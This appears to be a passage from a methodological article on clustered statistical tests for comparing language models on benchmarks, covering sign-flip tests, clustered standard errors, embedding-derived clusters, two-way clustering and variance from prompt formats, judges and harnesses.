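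A mixed model is most useful for comparing many models at once, but the comparisons still need a correction for multiple testing. In another simulation by Mandujano Reyes, with four equally good models and independent questions, uncorrected tests of all six pairs produced at least one false positive in 19% of 2,000 data sets. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%.

### Why permuting within clusters does not help

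Restricting permutations to items in the same cluster can't fix a test of the overall gap. Shuffling the paired differences among a passage's questions doesn't change the passage's total, so the mean doesn't change either. Every permutation reproduces the observed gap, and the p-value is always 1.

The evaluator could instead pool both models' scores on a passage and shuffle the model labels among them. This changes the gap, but it removes any advantage that one model has on the whole passage. In the earlier example with eight passages of five questions, the shuffled gap has a standard deviation of 4.7 questions instead of the true 14.1, so the test would reject even more often than one that flips single questions.

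Such a shuffle can still test a narrower hypothesis. Rua and colleagues tested whether their 13 models differed at all by shuffling the models' solutions within each combination of problem and language. This is valid under the sharp null when every solution is generated independently. It would not be valid for testing whether two models are equally good on average over a population of problems. To compare pairs of models, they resampled whole problems instead.

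Within-cluster permutations are also useful for studying whether A's lead depends on a property that varies inside clusters, such as question length. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) treats within-cluster permutations and whole-cluster sign flips in regression separately, each with its own conditions, and also combines them. Combining them doesn't help when testing the mean difference, because only the sign flips change the cluster totals.

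### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods that treat clusters as the independent unit, so all of them require clusters that are at least approximately independent. The cluster counts are rough guides, and the last column gives the p-value for the example with ten passages.

| Method | Further assumption | Clusters needed | Loss of power | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-cluster sign flips | Leads symmetric around zero | 6 or more | Slight, compared with a t-test on equally variable clusters | 0.098 |
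| t-test on cluster means | Leads roughly normal | 2 in principle, but about 10 for useful power | Larger when the clusters' variances differ | 0.077 |
| Clustered standard error with 1.96 | No cluster dominates | About 50 | None, but too many false positives with few clusters | 0.035 |
| Cluster bootstrap | No cluster dominates | About 50 | None, but too many false positives with few clusters | about 0.04 |
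| Mixed model with model-by-cluster effects | Normal effects with the assumed variances | About 10, with a t-distribution | Little if the model is right | 0.077 |

The sign-flip test is the safest choice for two models and a moderate number of clusters, unless the leads are clearly skewed. With hundreds of clusters, the methods give nearly the same results, and the clustered standard error is the easiest to calculate.

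Using clusters when the differences are independent reduces power only slightly if there are many clusters. With 14 equal clusters, a gap must be 2.16 standard errors to be significant in a t-test, instead of 1.96, so the smallest significant gap is about 10% larger. With 250 clusters, it is less than 1% larger.

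## What can be done when clusters are unknown, overlapping or few?

Flipping whole clusters requires a list that assigns every item to one cluster, and enough clusters to give the test some power. Some benchmarks have no such list, some contain items that belong to several clusters, and some have only a few clusters.

### Fewer than six clusters

With G clusters, the smallest two-sided p-value a sign-flip test can give is 2/2^G. With five clusters this is 0.063, so the test can never reject at the 5% level. With six it is 0.031, which the test reaches only if one model leads in all six. If model A has an 80% chance of leading in any one cluster, it leads in all six only 26% of the time. A leaderboard of ten models needs at least 11 clusters, because it has 45 pairs to compare and the Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.0011.

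A t-test on the cluster means has no such minimum. If A leads by 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points in five clusters, the t-test gives p = 0.002, while flipping the signs of the cluster means gives 0.063. The t-test gets its smaller p-value by assuming that the leads are normally distributed, and five values are too few to check that.

Bayesian models replace this assumption with others. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that standard confidence intervals fail on small benchmarks with clustered questions, and proposes a model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, which varies around the overall accuracy. One parameter sets how much these accuracies vary. With five clusters, the data contain little information about this parameter, so the result depends heavily on the prior the analyst chose for it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*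 (2025) recommends clustered standard errors with a small-sample correction, and asks researchers always to report the number of clusters and the ICC, which at least lets readers see how limited the evidence is.

Splitting large clusters into smaller ones produces more units, but the test then treats the pieces of one cluster as independent even though they still resemble each other.

### How the choice of clusters changes the answer

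Kotawala repeated his analysis of nine pairs of models on MMLU-Pro with several definitions of a cluster. A pair counts as unresolved if the benchmark is too small to detect the observed gap reliably.

| Clusters | Number of clusters | Unresolved pairs, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 14 | 4 |
| Halves of subjects | 28 | 5 |
| Subjects | 14 | 6 |
| Quarters by difficulty | 4 | 9 |

Random groups gave the same count as treating the questions as independent, as expected. Dropping one subject at a time kept the count at six for 11 of the 14 subjects and reduced it to five for the other three.

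For the half-subjects result, Kotawala put the odd-numbered questions of each subject in one cluster and the even-numbered ones in another. The two halves are still dependent, because a model that is better at law is better on both. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, halving the cluster size while keeping the same ICC(D) would cut the design effect from 31.5 to about 16, and the number of questions needed from 13,621 to about 7,100. The benchmark has 12,032 questions, so this is probably the pair that became resolved, even though there was no new evidence about it.

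Kotawala describes six as the midpoint of a range from five to nine. But nine is not a reasonable upper limit, because he formed the difficulty groups from the average accuracy of the same ten models he was comparing. Every model gets the easiest questions right and nearly every model gets the hardest wrong, so a real lead can only appear in between. If model A leads by 0, 8, 8 and 0 points in the four groups, its average lead is 4 points, but a t-test on the four groups gives p = 0.18, and adding more questions would not change that. The lead varies between groups because of how the analyst sorted the questions. A second edition of the benchmark would again contain easy and hard questions, so difficulty levels are fixed categories, not a sample.

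Grouping questions by whether just one of the models answered them correctly is worse still. Suppose A and B each answer half the questions correctly, independently of each other and from question to question. A's average lead over B is then 0.5 on the questions A gets right and −0.5 on those it gets wrong. As a result, the paired differences for two questions in the same group have a correlation of 0.5, even though the questions are independent. An analyst can avoid this by defining clusters before looking at any scores.

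The best evidence for a cluster is usually a record of how the items were made, but such records are easy to overlook. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much a judge model's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt, takes 250 relevance items from 50 topics and 250 coherence items from 92 documents. An earlier script did not use the field that records each item's source, so for two of the four tasks, the intervals it labelled as clustered by source were clustered by item. Resampling the sources instead of single items changed none of the paper's conclusions.

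### Finding clusters from the text

When no record of the clusters exists, an analyst can look for them in the items' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) first measures how clumped the embeddings of 15 sets of prompts are. It uses the Hopkins statistic, which compares the distances between neighbouring prompts with the distances from random points to the nearest prompt. The statistic is about 0.5 for points scattered uniformly at random and near 1 for tight clumps. The values ranged from 0.61 for a set of copyright prompts to 0.90 for MMLU's world history questions.

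This is weak evidence of dependence between scores. Real questions on a single subject fill only a small part of the space of possible embeddings, so almost any set of them would probably look clumped compared with evenly scattered points. The statistic also doesn't use the models' answers.

Their Bayesian model does use the answers. It works as follows:

1. Draw a number of clusters S from a prior distribution whose average is about half the number of prompts.
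2. Divide the prompts into S clusters by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. Assume that all the prompts in a cluster have the same success rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability.
4. Give more weight to values of S for which the observed results are more likely.
5. Average the success rates of the clusters, counting each cluster equally.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the clustered model on four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from Garak, a scanner for security weaknesses in language models. Two small language models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, answered each prompt 25 times. The clustered model predicted results on held-out prompts with an average error 4% to 73% lower than that of models that ignore clusters. Its expected log predictive density, a score that also rewards realistic uncertainty, was 20 to 450 units higher. The clustered model found one cluster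 for every 1.3 to 5.6 prompts.

The gains in prediction are good evidence that prompts with similar texts had similar success rates, but they don't show that the method gives valid comparisons of models. The next table shows attack success rates, with uncertainty intervals in brackets, for prompts that try to make a model print control codes for a computer terminal.

| Method | Mamba | Pythia | Gap in points |
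|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts treated as independent | 31% (22–40) | 21% (13–28) | 10 |
| Clusters from embeddings | 26% (24–28) | 24% (24–24) | 2 |
| Clusters labelled by people | 20% (20–20) | 23% (23–24) | −3 |

The gap changes sign because the three methods weight the prompts differently. A group of 20 near-identical prompts counts 20 times in the first row and once in the others. So Llewellyn and colleagues change the quantity they estimate as well as its uncertainty.

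The intervals also become narrower, although dependence between prompts should make them wider. The model includes the uncertainty about each cluster's success rate, which is small with 25 runs per prompt. It leaves out the uncertainty from having sampled these clusters and not others, so its intervals describe only the average over the clusters found. A claim about new kinds of attack would need an additional term for the variation between clusters, divided by the number of clusters.

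Comparing two models would also require clustering the paired differences, which Llewellyn and colleagues did not do. Similarity between item texts may not be enough to form these clusters. Ailem and colleagues found a clear link between item texts and model results on only one of four benchmarks. A study of 66 models by Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, concluded that nearby embeddings indicate a shared category and similar difficulty, but not that one prompt can replace another. Difficulty that both models share cancels out of the paired differences, so embeddings may partly capture something irrelevant to the comparison.

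When clusters are unknown, they can be learned from the distances between observations. Cao, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for Dependent Data with Learned Clusters*, do this with k-medoids, an algorithm that picks k central observations and assigns every other observation to the nearest one. The grouping doesn't use the outcomes. They then flip whole clusters or run a t-test on the cluster estimates. They also choose the number of clusters and the rejection threshold to maximize power while holding the false positive rate at its nominal level in a model of the data. The test's actual false positive rate approaches the nominal level if dependence fades with distance, the observations are spread fairly evenly, and few lie near a boundary between clusters.

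Embeddings probably violate the last two conditions. Fifty questions from one template form a dense clump in a mostly empty space. In many dimensions, nearly every point is also close to a boundary. In a square one unit wide, 19% of the area lies within 0.05 of an edge. The share is 65% in a ten-dimensional cube of the same width and over 99.99% in a hundred dimensions. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, although real texts vary along far fewer.

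### Similarity as a matter of degree

Ecologists avoid drawing cluster boundaries by using permutations that preserve spatial structure. The usual methods can't test a gap between two models, even with distances between embeddings in place of distances on a map, because they leave a variable's mean unchanged. This is true of Moran spectral randomization, which flips the signs of map patterns, and of sliding a map or limiting how far its values can move. The test statistic in a comparison of models is the mean of the paired differences, so every rearrangement would reproduce the observed gap. These methods could only test whether one model's lead depends on some other property of the items, such as their length.

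A bootstrap with correlated random multipliers comes closer to what is needed. *Gaussian approximation and spatially dependent wild bootstrap for high-dimensional spatial data* (2021) studies this approach for measurements at many places. Applied to a benchmark, it would multiply each deviation d_i − d̄ by a random number η_i with mean zero, where nearby items get similar multipliers. If D_ij is the distance between the embeddings of items i and j, the variance of the resulting sum is

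Σ_i Σ_j K(D_ij/ℓ) (d_i − d̄)(d_j − d̄),

where K is the correlation between two multipliers. It falls from 1 at distance zero towards 0, and ℓ sets how quickly. The formula keeps the covariances between similar items, which flipping items one at a time removes. If K is 1 within a cluster and 0 otherwise, the sum has the same variance as in Miller's clustered formula.

For this to work, the covariance between two items' paired differences must shrink toward zero as their embeddings get further apart, and the analyst must know roughly how fast. The benchmark must also cover many nearly independent regions. Even then, the test would be only approximately valid, and only in large samples.

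An analyst can check the first requirement by averaging (d_i − d̄)(d_j − d̄) over the closest pairs of items, then repeatedly shuffling the differences among the items to see what averages would arise by chance. The shuffle is valid here, as it is when geneticists use the Mantel test to test for spatial structure in a single variable. But a non-significant result should not reassure the analyst, because in large clusters a correlation too small to detect can still double the variance.

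No published study appears to apply spatially constrained permutations, or a bootstrap of this kind, to the embeddings of benchmark items, so it is unknown how such a test would perform on real benchmarks.

### Overlapping clusters

An item can share a template with some items and a topic with others. Suppose a benchmark has ten templates and ten topics, with one item for each combination, and the paired differences follow

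d_ij = a_i + b_j + e_ij,

where a_i is A's advantage on template i, b_j is its advantage on topic j, and e_ij is independent noise. Let the three variances be 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40. The mean of the 100 differences has a variance of 0.05/10 + 0.05/10 + 0.40/100 = 0.014.

Flipping single items implies a variance of 0.50/100 = 0.005, which gives a nominal 5% test an actual size of about 24% by the normal approximation. Flipping whole templates keeps the covariances within templates but removes those between items that share only a topic. The implied variance rises to 0.0095, but the actual size is still about 11%. Flipping whole topics instead removes the covariances between items that share only a template.

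No other partition helps, because a partition is safe only if items in different clusters are independent. Every item shares its template with nine others and its topic with another nine, and two such links are enough to connect any two items in the benchmark. The only safe partition therefore puts every item in one cluster. Multiplying a random sign for each item's template by a random sign for its topic, and using the product as the item's sign, doesn't help either. Two items from the same template then get independent signs because their topics differ, so the test loses their covariance again.

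Two-way clustering solves the problem by adding variances instead of flipping signs. The analyst calculates Miller's clustered standard error once by template, once by topic, and once by the combination of the two, and takes

SE² = SE²_template + SE²_topic − SE²_both.

The subtraction is necessary because the first two terms each count the pairs of items that share both a template and a topic. In the example this gives 0.0095 + 0.0095 − 0.005 = 0.014 on average, which is the correct variance. The method needs many templates and many topics, because each of the first two terms is unreliable when it is estimated from few clusters.

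The main alternative is a mixed model with a separate random effect for each grouping. *The Machine's Internal Clock* uses one for its human participants' judgments, since two judgments may share a person, a template or both. Groups can also be related to one another, as algebra is to geometry. *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering* (2026) allows for this in data grouped in two ways, for example by region and year. It uses separate random multipliers for the two groupings and correlates those of nearby regions and those of successive years. A version for benchmarks could correlate the multipliers of related topics in the same way.

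### One prompt format or one judge

Evaluators often run every item with the same prompt format, or have a single model judge all the answers. A format that suits model A shifts the differences on all items together, so the whole benchmark is one cluster. Flipping the signs of all the differences together gives a p-value of 2/2¹ = 1 for any data, while the clustered standard error is zero because the deviations from the overall mean add up to zero. Rearranging the items can't help, because a three-point shift from the format looks the same in the data as a true three-point lead.

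*Measured or Real?* shows how large such shifts can be. On ARC, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but led by 16.6 points when it contained two. This reversal was largely due to the layout of the prompt. When Llama received the same two examples as earlier turns of a conversation, its accuracy rose from 67% to 89%. Of 270 model pairs on four benchmarks, 16 significantly reversed order between the prompts with no examples and those with two, and 15 of these included Llama-3.2-3B.

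The paper also compared each model with itself, using half of its prompt wordings and answer orders for one side and half for the other, so any winner was false. When the paper pooled the two settings, it found a winner in 18.7% of the comparisons. Requiring a significant lead in the same direction in both settings reduced this to 3.6%. This stricter rule guards against some chance effects of wording, but its intervals still leave out the uncertainty from the choice of wordings.

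Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured these shared effects by varying prompts, judges and settings on the same items. He fitted a mixed model with separate variances for items, prompt wordings, judges and their combinations. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_judge/M + smaller terms,

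for N items, V prompt wordings and M judges. More items reduce only the first term. If V and M are both 1, the other two never shrink, and the data contain nothing from which to estimate them.

In Messing's largest experiment, three judge models with five prompt wordings each scored 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. He then simulated an analyst who uses one judge and one wording. At 100 matches, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all judges and wordings reasonably often. At 2,000 matches, it did so only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result of one setup. Intervals that included the variation between setups contained the average at least 95% of the time.

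The largest source of variance depends on the benchmark. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing used 141 answers from four models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, which needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the items and 2.7% from prompt wording. Messing had excluded a fifth wording that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter. Including it would have raised the prompt's share to 70%, so the result depends on which prompts count as equivalent.

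These shares describe average scores and can differ for comparisons between models. If a judge is equally strict with both models, its strictness cancels out of the paired differences, but any tendency of a judge or a format to favour one model over the other remains. Messing notes that his framework does not yet include this interaction for judges, so the 43.8% may greatly overstate judges' effect on a comparison.

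For formats, he estimated the interaction from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for AI agents, using data on 17 models and six harnesses (the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools). The leaderboard's intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When variation between tasks and harnesses is included, the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs, though overlap alone does not rule out a significant difference.

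Apart from shifts common to all models, a model's score varied across harnesses with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these shifts are independent between models, harness variation alone gives the gap between two models a standard deviation of 4.9 points. A comparison under one harness then has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, however many tasks it includes. Averaging over six harnesses reduces the margin to about 4 points.

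An evaluator who wants to generalize beyond one format therefore has to run the items under several, because rerunning the same format reduces only the noise in the answers. Each format gives one estimate of A's lead. If six formats all favour A, flipping the signs of the six estimates gives p = 0.031. This test treats the items as fixed. If the claim also covers new items, then items and formats are overlapping clusters, and the two-way formula applies. With fewer runs, the evaluator can limit the claim to the format used, such as accuracy with two examples in a named template. The format is then fixed and adds no uncertainty.
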